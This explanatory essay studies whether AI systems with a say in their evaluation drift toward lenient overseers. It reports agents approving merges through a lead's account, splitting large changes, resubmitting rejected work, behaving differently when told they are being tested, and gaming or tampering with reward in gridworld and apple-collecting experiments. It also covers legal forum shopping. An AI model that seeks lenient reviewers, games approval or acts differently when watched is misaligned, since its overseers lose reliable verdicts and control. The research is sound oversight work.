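# Would an AI that picks its own overseers choose the most lenient ones?

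## What would it mean for an AI to pick its overseers?

People and other AI systems check much of the work that AI systems produce. An overseer is a person or AI system that approves or rejects an AI's work, or whose verdicts help train the AI. Normally the developer, or the company that uses the AI, chooses the overseer. In some arrangements the AI has a say, and the concern is that it would drift toward lenient overseers, meaning those who tend to approve work that a careful expert would reject.

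A simple example is a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands with little supervision. Suppose it has finished a change to a company's software and opened a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the shared codebase. Company policy requires one approval from someone other than the author. The agent may ask any of five reviewers, and any of them can give the required approval. One reads every line and often sends work back, while another approves most changes within minutes.

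Something close to an AI picking its overseers already happens. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London startup where agents opened, approved and merged pull requests through their human colleagues' accounts. From 3 October 2026, the company required one approval for each merge to its main branch. Excluding automated dependency updates, all 263 merges over the next two weeks met this rule, but in 71 of them the only valid approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account. In some of these the agent was passing on the lead's decision, and in others the lead had left the decision to the agent. No record distinguishes the two. The case shows that a one-approval rule does little to determine who or what approves a change. However, the lead set up this workflow, so it isn't evidence that agents seek out lenient reviewers.

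Bashi AI is not unusual in letting AI review AI. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had received at least one AI review. In most of those, the same product had written and reviewed the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined popular repositories and found that agents were the only recorded reviewers for about 59% of the agent-written pull requests that got any review, though a maintainer can read code without leaving a record.

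### How a verdict becomes a reward

A feedback pipeline is the series of steps that carries an AI's outputs to overseers and returns their verdicts as approval or training signal. In training, the model produces several answers to a prompt, and an overseer scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the process repeats with another prompt. The score is the reward, the number that training pushes the model to increase.

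The score can come from different sources. In the classic method, which *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) traces to systems such as OpenAI's InstructGPT, people compare two answers and mark the better one. A separate reward model learns from many such comparisons to give each answer a single number *r*, fitted so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. The reward model then scores new answers that no person has seen. For mathematics and code, a mechanical check, such as running a program's tests, can replace the people.

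Much work has no answer key, so developers evaluate it with a judge model, a language model that scores or approves an AI system's output. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic form as a model that receives the work and some context, such as a list of criteria, and returns a verdict. Newer versions also run code or look up facts before giving a verdict. Developers use the verdicts to supply rewards, compare models and filter training data.

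*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to calculate the reward. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for faults. The judge model marks each criterion yes or no, and the reward is the sum of the weights marked yes divided by the sum of the positive weights. For example, a medical answer might earn 5 points for a correct diagnosis and 3 for telling the patient to see a doctor, but lose 4 for an invented dosage. Its reward should be (5 + 3 − 4)/8, or 0.5. If the judge model misses the invented dosage, the reward is 1, and training treats the answer as perfect.

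Errors like this need not ruin training. Plesner and colleagues trained small models with judge models that varied widely in price and found that cheap judges often did nearly as well as the best, although one weak judge left the smallest trainee well below its starting point. This is reassuring about overseers who make mistakes. But the researchers assigned each trainee a single judge, so the experiments are much less informative about a trainee that can steer its work toward the overseer whose mistakes help it.

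Unlike reward, approval in everyday use doesn't change the model unless a developer later trains on the record of what reviewers accepted. Merging a pull request, for example, changes a company's software but not the model. Information about reviewers could still reach later sessions without any training. At Bashi AI, agent sessions read memory files that held standing corrections from earlier sessions, including 45 corrections from a period of less than three weeks. Such files could also hold a note that a certain reviewer is quick to approve.

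### Four ways in which choice enters

The coding agent in the example names its reviewer, but choosing the reviewer's settings can have much the same effect. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) introduced a way for scripts and internal tools to request a review from Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, and to set the level of effort for each request. That setting matters more when Copilot's approval counts toward the number that a repository requires. Administrators can allow this, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), though the option is off by default. In repositories that allow it, an agent running the script could request a light review every time. Someone would have to measure whether light reviews let through more bad code, but they probably wouldn't let through less.

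An AI that cannot choose its reviewers can still influence the outcome by resubmitting its work. Most resubmissions are honest attempts to fix a fault the reviewer found, but some are no better than the original and merely get another chance at approval. If a reviewer wrongly approves flawed work with probability *p*, and the verdicts are independent, the chance of at least one approval in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a reviewer who errs one time in ten, ten attempts give the flawed work about a 65% chance of approval. Real attempts are not independent, and the dependence can help the author. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), on AI reviewers of scientific manuscripts, points out that authors who can query a reviewer repeatedly can adjust wording and presentation until the judgment changes. Human reviewers also tire. One of Bashi AI's engineers told Manji that approving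 a pull request again after an update that left the changes untouched took "close to zero effort".

An agent may also decide which work goes to review, and in what form. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the documentation for a tool that enforces approval rules on GitHub, describes policies that require more reviewers for risky files and can depend on how many lines changed or which branch the change targets. An agent that decides how to split a large change therefore has some control over which rule applies to each piece. On 14 October an agent at Bashi AI merged seven linked pull requests into working branches in 58 seconds. Six of them had been approved only in an older version, and their required check had not yet started. The company's rule covered only the main and production branches, so the agent broke no rule, and an engineer approved the combined change before it reached the main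 branch. But the agent's plan determined what the engineer had to approve, which was a single change of 1,325 lines across 56 files.

Finally, an AI that can't influence who evaluates it can still behave differently depending on who does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the environment measured agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% against 53%). The experiment was a couple of days' work on one environment, and it compared announced with unannounced testing, not a strict rater with a lax one. An AI that can adjust to whether a test is announced could plausibly also adjust to how strict its overseer is, and each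 overseer would then see only the behaviour that suits them.

### Intention and habit

Suppose the coding agent keeps asking the quick reviewer. The log of requests wouldn't show whether it is avoiding scrutiny on purpose. It may have worked out that she misses things and ask her for that reason. Or it may have no such aim. Past training runs in which it happened to ask her may have ended in approval more often, and training reinforced whatever the agent did before approval, including asking her.

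An experiment could test whether an agent wants a lax reviewer or picks one out of habit. The experimenters would have the reviewers swap standards and tell the agent about the swap. An agent that wanted a lax reviewer would switch immediately, whereas one acting out of habit would keep choosing its usual reviewer until enough rejections broke the habit.

Evidence from inside current models does not settle which description fits. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, on transcripts from its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the readouts linked the model's treatment of the situation as a test to a concrete choice it made. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed behaviour. A model that recognises a test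 may become more careful out of caution, or because training rewarded careful behaviour in tests. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic asks for consistent behaviour whether or not the model thinks someone is observing it. This would rule out both an evasive plan and an evasive habit.

For the question of drift, habit is enough, and it requires much less of the AI.

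### Three conditions for drift

Where an AI has some influence over its evaluation, drift toward lenient overseers should depend on three conditions. The overseers must differ in leniency, or the AI would gain nothing by choosing among them. The AI must be able to tell them apart, or it could not learn which to choose. And their verdicts must affect its reward, or training would not push it toward either lenient or strict overseers.

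Human reviewers of AI-written code appear to differ in leniency. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. Fifty-two of them never approved one, and five always did. Approval rates are only a rough guide to leniency, since these people reviewed different code and some may only ever leave comments. Between the first and last tenth of a reviewer's reviews, approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4% on average, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved over those months, but Yu and colleagues think fading scrutiny fits the pattern better. A reviewer who started out strict may therefore later appeal to an AI that wants lenient oversight.

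The second condition is easy to meet on GitHub, where each reviewer's account name is visible. Without names, any cue that correlates with leniency will do, such as a typical response time or a turn of phrase in the instructions, and the AI can pick up on it without having a concept of leniency. An agent that can resubmit rejected work doesn't need to meet the condition at all. If it keeps sending the work back to randomly drawn reviewers, it will get most of its approvals from the lenient ones without knowing which they are.

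The third condition is the hardest for outsiders to check, because it depends on what developers do with the verdicts. The Bashi AI records contain no sign that anyone used the approvals to train a model.

### The comparison with courts

Lawyers have long dealt with a version of this problem in choosing a forum, the court where a case proceeds. CRS's *Where a Suit Can Proceed* (2024), a briefing from the research service of the US Congress, explains the two sets of rules that limit the options. Jurisdiction concerns a court's power over the parties and the subject of the dispute, while venue concerns the proper location, often where a defendant lives or where the events took place. The rules frequently leave a plaintiff, the party who brings the suit, with several permissible courts. Someone who challenges a nationwide policy may have many, because the policy affects people everywhere.

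Each federal trial court in the United States covers a geographic district, and some districts are split into divisions. A court normally assigns each new case at random to one of the district's judges, which, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee points out, stops lawyers from picking their judge and judges from picking their cases. But districts have considerable freedom to set their own procedures, and some divisions have only one or two judges. If a district assigns cases within the division where the plaintiff files, the plaintiff can effectively choose a judge by filing in one of these small divisions.

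Forum shopping and judge shopping differ in this way. A forum shopper picks the available court most likely to favour the case, perhaps because of its earlier rulings on the same point of law. A judge shopper files so that one particular judge will hear the case. The Federal Lawyer's *Forum Shoppers Beware* (2024) uses the example of Amarillo, a single-judge division in the Northern District of Texas. A plaintiff who filed there could be nearly certain of getting that judge, compared with a 6.25% chance in a random draw among the district's sixteen judges. Patent owners found they could do something similar in Waco, in another Texas district. The coding agent that asks for the quick reviewer by name is judge shopping, while one that routes its changes through a branch with looser rules is closer to forum shopping.

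The comparison with litigants who shop for a favourable court is weak in several places. Litigants choose a court deliberately, with lawyers who research judges and plan where to file, while an AI may have only a reinforced habit. Litigants also have opponents who can object. A defendant can sometimes move a case from state to federal court, or get it dismissed or transferred because the plaintiff chose an improper venue, and courts can step in on their own initiative. A coding agent that picks a soft reviewer faces no opposing party with a reason to object. Finally, judges can disagree in good faith about what the law means, so a judge who favours a plaintiff may be right, whereas a lenient overseer, by definition, approves work that a careful expert would reject.

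A plaintiff files a given case once or a few times, and even a busy law firm sees a limited number of judges. An AI system may make millions of requests, so training can pick up differences far too small for a lawyer to notice. If one reviewer approves 51% of the work and another 49%, you couldn't tell them apart after twenty cases each. After ten thousand cases each, the gap is nearly three times what chance alone would typically produce.

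## Why would training on approval favour lenient overseers?

Suppose an AI sends each piece of its work to one of three overseers, who would approve 60%, 70% and 90% of the same work. At first it picks each overseer equally often. The developer trains it in rounds, and each round multiplies its tendency to pick an overseer by that overseer's approval rate. These numbers are only illustrative, but over many rounds, even a moderate difference in leniency can lead the AI to pick the most lenient overseer almost every time.

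| Rounds of training | Picks the 60% overseer | Picks the 70% overseer | Picks the 90% overseer | Work approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 73% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% | 41% | 75% |
| 5 | 9% | 20% | 71% | 83% |
| 10 | 2% | 7% | 91% | 88% |

The quality of the work is the same in every row. A developer who looked only at the approval rate would see it rise by 15 points and might conclude that the AI had improved.

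The multiplication comes from training only on approved examples. Suppose an AI sends 100 requests to each of three overseers, who approve 60, 70 and 90 of them. The most lenient overseer accounts for 90 of the 220 approvals, or 41%. If the developer trains the AI to imitate only the approved examples, it will learn to pick that overseer 41% of the time, up from a third, and the next round of training starts from that rate. The coding agent's habit of asking the quick reviewer could form in the same way, without any plan to avoid scrutiny.

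Developers do train models this way. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used expert iteration on school maths problems. In one version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, a filter kept those with the right final answer, and the model trained on these before the next round. Raters found a faulty step in about 20% of its correct answers, compared with 11% for a model that had learned from human-written solutions. The raters often disagreed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a filter on final answers cannot remove bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. Filtering on approval has a similar limit, because it cannot remove a habit of asking the easy reviewer.

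Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a general version of the result. In their model, people pick their favourite from several outputs, such as images, and the next generation of the model trains on the favourites. Each round raises the expected reward by at least an amount proportional to its variance, a measure of how much the outputs differ in reward. Eventually only the highest-reward outputs remain. In the three-overseer illustration, the average approval rate rises each round by exactly the variance of the approval rates divided by their average, which comes to 2.1 points in the first round. Small differences in approval rates can therefore have a large effect, but only over many rounds. With two overseers who approve 51% and 49%, the more lenient one's share would grow from half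 to 98% in a hundred rounds.

### What slows the drift

Real training rarely runs unchecked like this. *SIFR* (2026), a paper on models that generate data such as images, reports that repeated reward-weighted training fails in practice, partly because the outputs collapse towards the few that score highest. Developers commonly limit this drift by mixing in data from elsewhere or penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. If half of the training examples in every round came from the original, unfiltered AI, the most lenient overseer's share in the illustration would level off at about 41% instead of approaching 100%.

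A penalty also limits the drift without removing it. Ferbach and colleagues show that when people choose from a very large number of candidates, *t* rounds of selection are equivalent to one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of weight 1/*t*, so weakening the penalty has the same effect as adding rounds. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) describes the same link in the other direction. If one samples outputs from the starting model and accepts each with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward, the accepted outputs follow the distribution that penalised reinforcement learning aims for.

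A similar guarantee holds for pass/fail rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models, and proves under mild assumptions that it settles at a higher success rate than the starting model's, where success means only a reward of 1. If the reward comes from an overseer the AI picked, the guarantee is of a higher approval rate, which the AI could reach by doing better work or by picking a more lenient overseer.

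Training on approval also rewards better work, and an AI that can easily improve may do that first. But this incentive weakens as the AI picks lenient overseers more often. In the illustration, flawless work would raise the approval rate from 60% to 100% with the strictest overseer, but only from 90% to 100% with the most lenient.

### When there is no drift

The AI's choice of overseer won't drift if it cannot tell the overseers apart, if they agree, or if their verdicts don't affect its reward.

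An agent can gain approval by choosing between overseers even if they have the same average approval rate. Suppose half of a company's code changes are to its database and half are to its interface. One reviewer approves 90% of database changes and 50% of interface changes, and the other does the reverse. Each approves 70% overall, but an agent that sends each change to the reviewer more likely to approve it gets 90% approval. A developer who compared only the reviewers' averages would miss this opportunity for the agent.

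If the reward comes from a separate, fixed grader, such as tests the developer chose, the overseers' verdicts don't affect it. However, the AI may still be able to influence the grader's conclusions. *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (2026) studied agents that look for equations to explain simulated data, and found that letting an agent choose its own evidence changed the conclusion of a fixed verifier. Errors almost disappeared when four prescribed views of the data had to agree. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an older case in which people compared video clips of a robot claw learning to grasp an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues for depth.

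### The child who asks a parent for career advice

So far the AI's goal has been fixed. It seeks approval, and has come to favour whoever gives it most readily. The overseer can matter even more if their answer decides the goal itself. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that tries to earn as much reward as possible while still learning its reward function, the rule that sets how much reward each course of events earns.

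In the paper's running example, a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor asks either the mother or the father and treats the answer as final. Success comes more easily in banking, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. The child would therefore do better to hear "banker", and the question is whether it can get that answer by choosing which parent to ask.

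A few definitions make this precise. A history *h* is the full record of the agent's actions and observations. A policy *π* is a rule for choosing actions. An environment *μ* is a way the world might respond, which in this case means what each parent would say. The agent starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible environments. The learning process is a rule that gives, for each complete history, the probability *P*(*R* | *h*) that *R* is the correct reward function. After the child hears "banker", for example, the banker function has probability 1. Averaging the reward functions by their probabilities gives the expected reward function:

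*e*(*h*) = Σ*R* *P*(*R* | *h*) · *R*

The process is unriggable if, from any partial history *g* onwards, the average

Σ*h* *P*(*h* | *g*, *π*) · *e*(*h*)

is the same for every policy *π*. The agent's actions may change what it learns on a particular occasion, but on average they can't push the result in any direction. If some policies give a different average, the process is riggable.

Being uninfluenceable is a stricter requirement. There must be probabilities *P*(*R* | *μ*), which depend on the environment alone, such that for every history

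*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ*μ* *P*(*R* | *μ*) · *P*(*μ* | *h*)

In an uninfluenceable process, the world already determines which reward function is correct (or how likely each one is), and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which world it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse also holds on average if the set of environments is large enough, but it can fail for a particular set.

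Whether the child's process has these properties depends on the prior. If the parents always agree, and are as likely to say "banker" as "doctor", the process is uninfluenceable, because either parent will reveal the one right answer.

Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. Asking either one leads to banking half the time, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable. A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain of banking, so banking must be correct in every world where she would say that, including the one where the father would say "doctor". A child who asks the father and hears "doctor" becomes certain of medicine, so medicine must be correct in that same world. Both can't be correct, so no fact about the world determines which career is.

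Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The process is now riggable, because the child can pick a career by picking a parent. A coding agent that knows how its reviewers' standards differ is in much the same position, since it can choose a standard by choosing a reviewer. If all the reviewers applied the same standard, asking any of them would be a way to find out what it is.

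Being unriggable may not be enough, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a game of chess. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and normally the agent earns reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to swap the two reward functions, so that it earns reward if its own side loses. The process is unriggable because, with or without the swap, the agent has an even chance of being assigned the reward function that favours a white win. Yet the agent will choose the swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

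### What the agents did in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues then built the example as a small grid. The money is one step north of the agent's starting square and the stethoscope one step south, while the father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Entering the money square gives a reward of 10 under the banker function, and entering the stethoscope square gives a reward of 1 under the doctor function. Every step subtracts 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each function half weight.

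The standard agent uses this learning process unchanged. A comparison agent instead treats whatever the mother would say as correct, whether or not it asks her. The researchers also measured true reward by the mother's answer. They trained both agents by trial and error, running each set-up 1,000 times. The last two rows of the table show rewards averaged over the parents' possible answers.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Reward by its own count | True reward | Comparison agent's reward |
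|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then back to the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

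In the first case, the standard agent wastes four steps. After training, it can predict that the mother will say "banker", but its reward function only changes once she has said it, so it has to walk over and get an answer it already expects. The comparison agent goes straight to the money.

In the second, more worrying case, either parent would tell the agent to become a doctor, which pays little, so it avoids them both. While it stays uncertain, it can count the money at half value and expect 4.9. But by the standard the parents would have given it, it earns nothing and loses 0.1 for the step. An AI with a say in its evaluation could likewise prefer no overseer to a strict one, and counting rejections would not reveal this.

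In the third case, the agent asks the father because he is closer. He is no more lenient than the mother, but when the two disagree, the agent ends up with the wrong career. An agent that chooses reviewers for speed could go wrong in the same way. The agents were very simple and their world had twelve squares, so the runs show what the incentives lead to once an agent has learned them fully, but they are weak evidence of how often a language model would behave like this.

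### Giving up reward with certainty

A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose a policy that is worse by every standard the agent might adopt. Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy "sacrifices reward with certainty" to another if every outcome the first can produce is worse than every outcome the second can produce, according to every reward function the agent could learn.

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it will ask the mother even with a penalty of 1 for doing so. Asking her gives it the banker function and a reward of 10 − 1 = 9, whereas asking the father would give it the doctor function and a reward of 1. But both functions include the penalty, so asking the mother is the worse choice under either one. The child accepts a guaranteed loss to control which function it will have. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be waiting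 an extra day for the lenient reviewer, even though every reviewer would count the delay as a fault.

An agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty if it maximises its expected reward. The theorem is that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces the reward functions with others, preserving averages, but keeps the rest of the process, including which answers lead to which function. So a riggable process need not lead to such a sacrifice, but nothing in the process prevents one if the rewards are arranged badly.

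The proof constructs a case where the agent takes an action that both possible reward functions rate lower. If a process is riggable, there must be a point where two actions, A and B, lead on average to different reward functions. The proof relabels the functions so that the one the agent learns after A gives 1 for A and 2 for B, while the one it learns after B gives −1 for A and 0 for B. Both functions rate B one point higher, but the agent receives 1 if it takes A and 0 if it takes B, so it takes A.

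### The counterfactual remedy

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward function on what would have happened if the agent had not been in a position to interfere. In their example, an agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago can't influence it. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own message. But if it refers to what someone would have written in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, writing its own message doesn't help the agent, because that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

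Formally, the designer chooses a default policy *π* and asks what the original learning process would have produced under it:

*P*(*R* | *μ*) = Σ*h* *P*(*h* | *π*, *μ*) · *P*(*R* | *h*)

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default policy, not on the agent's actual behaviour. Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable this way. The comparison agent in the gridworld works like this, with "walk to the mother" as its default policy.

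For the coding agent, the developer could set a default rule for assigning reviewers and base the reward on the verdict the default reviewer would have given. The agent would then gain nothing by asking someone else. However, if the rule sends everything to a lenient reviewer, the process is still lenient even though the agent can't influence it. When the default reviewer hasn't reviewed the work, someone also has to estimate what their verdict would have been, which is harder than recording an actual verdict.

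Armstrong and colleagues themselves raise a more basic objection. If people can modify a learning process while it is running, "it will almost certainly be riggable", because they will revise the agent's goal in response to what they see, and the agent's actions affect what they see. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore work out a great deal in advance, including what exactly counts as "asking" and as a "parent". This is a problem for feedback pipelines, because a major purpose of human feedback is to correct mistakes that nobody foresaw. The researchers leave open whether a process could be almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

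### Theory since then

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) developed these ideas alongside that work, and its revised version discusses a drawback of the remedy. A counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the default policy, even when the correction addresses a problem the agent itself caused. The paper also considers an agent that treats what people tell it as evidence about a fixed intended goal. This agent has no incentive to push the evidence one way, but it too may ignore a valid correction if its designer has misjudged how people's feedback relates to what they want. Both kinds of agent may still seek more information, and so prefer an informative overseer, which is often desirable.

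Their solution to the problem of run-time changes is an agent that plans as if its current reward function will stay in force. In their example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. It is meant to collect diamonds, but its reward function initially rewards rocks, and the user corrects the function when the agent passes by. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles. A standard agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. Their agent neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it collects diamonds once the user has corrected the function. People can therefore change its goal while it runs, and it has no reason to resist or encourage the change.

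This works less well for the choice of reviewers. If the current reward function is "get approval from whoever reviews the work", an agent can maximise it without changing it, by choosing a lenient reviewer. To prevent this, the developer would have to define the reward in terms of the quality of the work, which is what the reviewers were supposed to measure.

An AI might also make its overseer more lenient instead of looking for one who already is. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose standards change in response to the AI. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. The first showing gets a reward of −100 because Bob dislikes it, but it changes his tastes so that each later one gets +100. If the system scores each reaction by Bob's standards at the time and plans more than two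 steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him. A shorter planning horizon would prevent this, but it can encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait that gets an immediate reward and loses the user's trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for such a system and found flaws in all of them. One closely resembles the counterfactual remedy because it uses the standards people would have had if the AI had done nothing, but it can still lead to harmful influence. In one example, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. Without the AI's help he would never pursue poetry, so his standards would stay the same, and by those standards the AI should push him into it. Other objectives were so cautious that in many settings the AI's best option was to do nothing. The examples are deliberately simple, so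 they show that each objective can fail, but not that it usually would.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) takes a more practical approach, separating the action the agent carries out from the action it gets feedback on. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other, and training adjusts only the probability of the action it asked about. If the action it carried out makes the feedback more generous, the extra approval goes to the other, unrelated action. This extra approval cancels out on average if it is the same size for every action the agent might ask about.

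The experiment used a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. Movable blocks stored the feedback, so an agent could corrupt its own score by pushing them. Standard reinforcement learning led to tampering in 78% of episodes and an average return of 1.0. An agent that learned from approval of its own actions tampered in 18% of episodes. The decoupled version tampered in 6%, with an average return of 13.7. An agent whose training feedback could not be corrupted also tampered in 6%, with an average return of 14.8. Decoupling therefore removed most of the remaining tampering, although much of the improvement over standard training came from using approval and from not planning ahead.

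If a coding agent were trained this way, asking the lenient reviewer would earn a more generous verdict on some other action, so it wouldn't strengthen the habit of asking her. But Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their key assumption, a bonus of equal size for every action, is probably too strong for many real settings. It fails when an action raises the feedback on itself more than on other actions, as when a reviewer approves of having been chosen. Leniency also tends to raise verdicts on bad work more than on good work, which a strict reviewer would have approved anyway. Even if the agent had no reason to seek out the lenient reviewer, it would learn less from her verdicts about the difference between good and bad work.

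## How far do litigants go to get a favourable judge?

Suppose plaintiffs win 70% of their cases in one court and 40% in another. The first court may be more generous to plaintiffs, or it may receive stronger cases. It is hard to tell which when plaintiffs choose where to file, because their choices determine which cases each court receives. A generous court may even have an ordinary win rate if enough plaintiffs with weak cases file there, and they often have the most to gain from doing so. A developer would have the same problem comparing reviewers' approval rates once an agent had begun to choose among them.

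### What happens when a case moves

A federal judge can transfer a case from the plaintiff's chosen court to another permissible court "in the interest of justice", usually at the defendant's request. In three million federal civil cases, plaintiffs won 58% of the judgments in cases that stayed in the original court, but only 29% in transferred cases. Clermont and Eisenberg warn in *Simplifying the Choice of Forum* (1997) that this gap exaggerates the effect of losing one's chosen court.

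Default judgments, which plaintiffs typically win because the defendant never responds, explain about half of the 29-point gap in win rates between untransferred and transferred cases. They made up about 32% of judgments in untransferred cases but only 4% in transferred ones, since a defendant who asks for a transfer has responded. Without defaults, plaintiffs won 41% of judgments in untransferred cases and 27% in transferred ones. Steinberg (1997), in the article that Clermont and Eisenberg were answering, pointed out that the 28-point difference in default rates almost matches the gap in win rates. But subtracting one from the other overstates the effect of defaults, because leaving them out also shrinks the total used to calculate the win rates.

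Clermont and Eisenberg then used regression to adjust for the recorded differences between the two groups of cases, and estimated that a transfer reduces a plaintiff's chance of winning from 50% to 40%. They got a similar result, 50% to 39%, for cases that defendants moved from state to federal court. The true effect could be larger, because plaintiffs seem to abandon more cases after a transfer, and the win rates cover only cases that reached judgment. It could also be smaller, because the regression adjusts only for what the records contain, and defendants may fight hardest over the court when they have a good defence that the records don't show.

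Even a perfect estimate would apply to few cases, because fewer than 5% involve a request for transfer and judges grant transfers mainly when the choice of court matters a lot. Clermont and Eisenberg themselves think that most plaintiffs choose a basically fair court. Win rates also can't show which court was right. Steinberg objected that a transfer may just replace the plaintiff's favourite court with the defendant's. Clermont and Eisenberg replied that the defendant has to persuade a judge, who is usually more neutral than either side. Their reply is a reasonable argument for trusting the second court, but it is based on how transfers work rather than on the data.

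### The Waco experiment

A more informative test would take away the plaintiffs' choice of judge and leave everything else the same. Something close to this happened in Waco, Texas. Alan Albright, a former patent lawyer, became a federal judge in the Western District of Texas in September 2018. He lived in Austin but set up his chambers 100 miles away in the empty Waco courthouse, where the district's rules gave him every civil case. He also let patent owners know that he wanted their cases. Patent filings in the district rose from 17 every three months to about 140, and by 2021 Waco was receiving a quarter of all patent suits in the United States. Plaintiffs needed no connection to Waco because the venue rules apply to the whole district, and many technology companies have offices in Austin.

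On 25 July 2022, the district's chief judge ordered the court to spread Waco's new patent cases at random among its twelve judges. Ganglmair, Helmers and Love (2024) studied the effect in *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?*, using filings from July 2017 to October 2023. Albright's share of new Waco patent cases fell from 100% to an average of 11%. The district had averaged 76 patent filings a month in the year before the order, which reduced this by about 54 a month, or 71%, compared with the trend in 78 other district courts. Plaintiffs did not switch to Austin or the district's other divisions, so they had apparently been coming for the judge rather than the local juries or the district's rules. The study has since appeared in the Journal of Empirical Legal Studies as *Randomly Albright* (Helmers, Ganglmair and Love, 2026), and its abstract reports the same main findings.

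The 11% figure leaves out related cases. If a plaintiff already had a suit pending over the same patent, the new suit went to the same judge, usually Albright. Bloomberg Law's *The West Texas Exodus in Patent Law Didn’t Materialize* put his share of all the district's patent cases at 38% in August 2022, the first full month after the order. Over the whole of 2022 he received 668 of 863, and the district remained the most popular in the country for patent suits. Ganglmair and colleagues separated out related cases only from the date of the order, so their average of 76 before the order includes them. The 71% figure therefore probably overstates the fall in total filings, especially in the first few months, when many earlier suits were still open.

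### When Waco is worth choosing

Ganglmair and colleagues also built a model of the plaintiff's decision. The plaintiff wins at trial with probability *ω* and receives a prize *W*. If the plaintiff loses, there is a probability *μ* that the patent turns out to be invalid, which costs the plaintiff *N* in future licence fees. This probability is *μ*L with Albright and a higher *μ*H with any other judge. Most cases settle, and the model gives an expected settlement of

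*S* = *ωW* − (1 − *ω*)*μN*/2 + (*c*D − *c*P)/2

where *c*D and *c*P are the two sides' legal costs. The risk of invalidation counts for only half because each side has an even chance of making the one settlement offer, and the risk lowers the offer only when the defendant makes it.

Filing in Waco has a price. The plaintiff can sue only companies with a presence in the district, so the prize there, *W*L, may be smaller than the best prize elsewhere, *W*H. Moving to another court costs *k*. If *ρ* is the probability of getting Albright, the plaintiff prefers Waco when

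*ρ*(1 − *ω*)(*μ*H − *μ*L)*N*/2 ≥ *ω*(*W*H − *W*L) − *k*

The left side is the benefit of a safer patent, and the right side is the value of the larger prize elsewhere minus the cost of moving.

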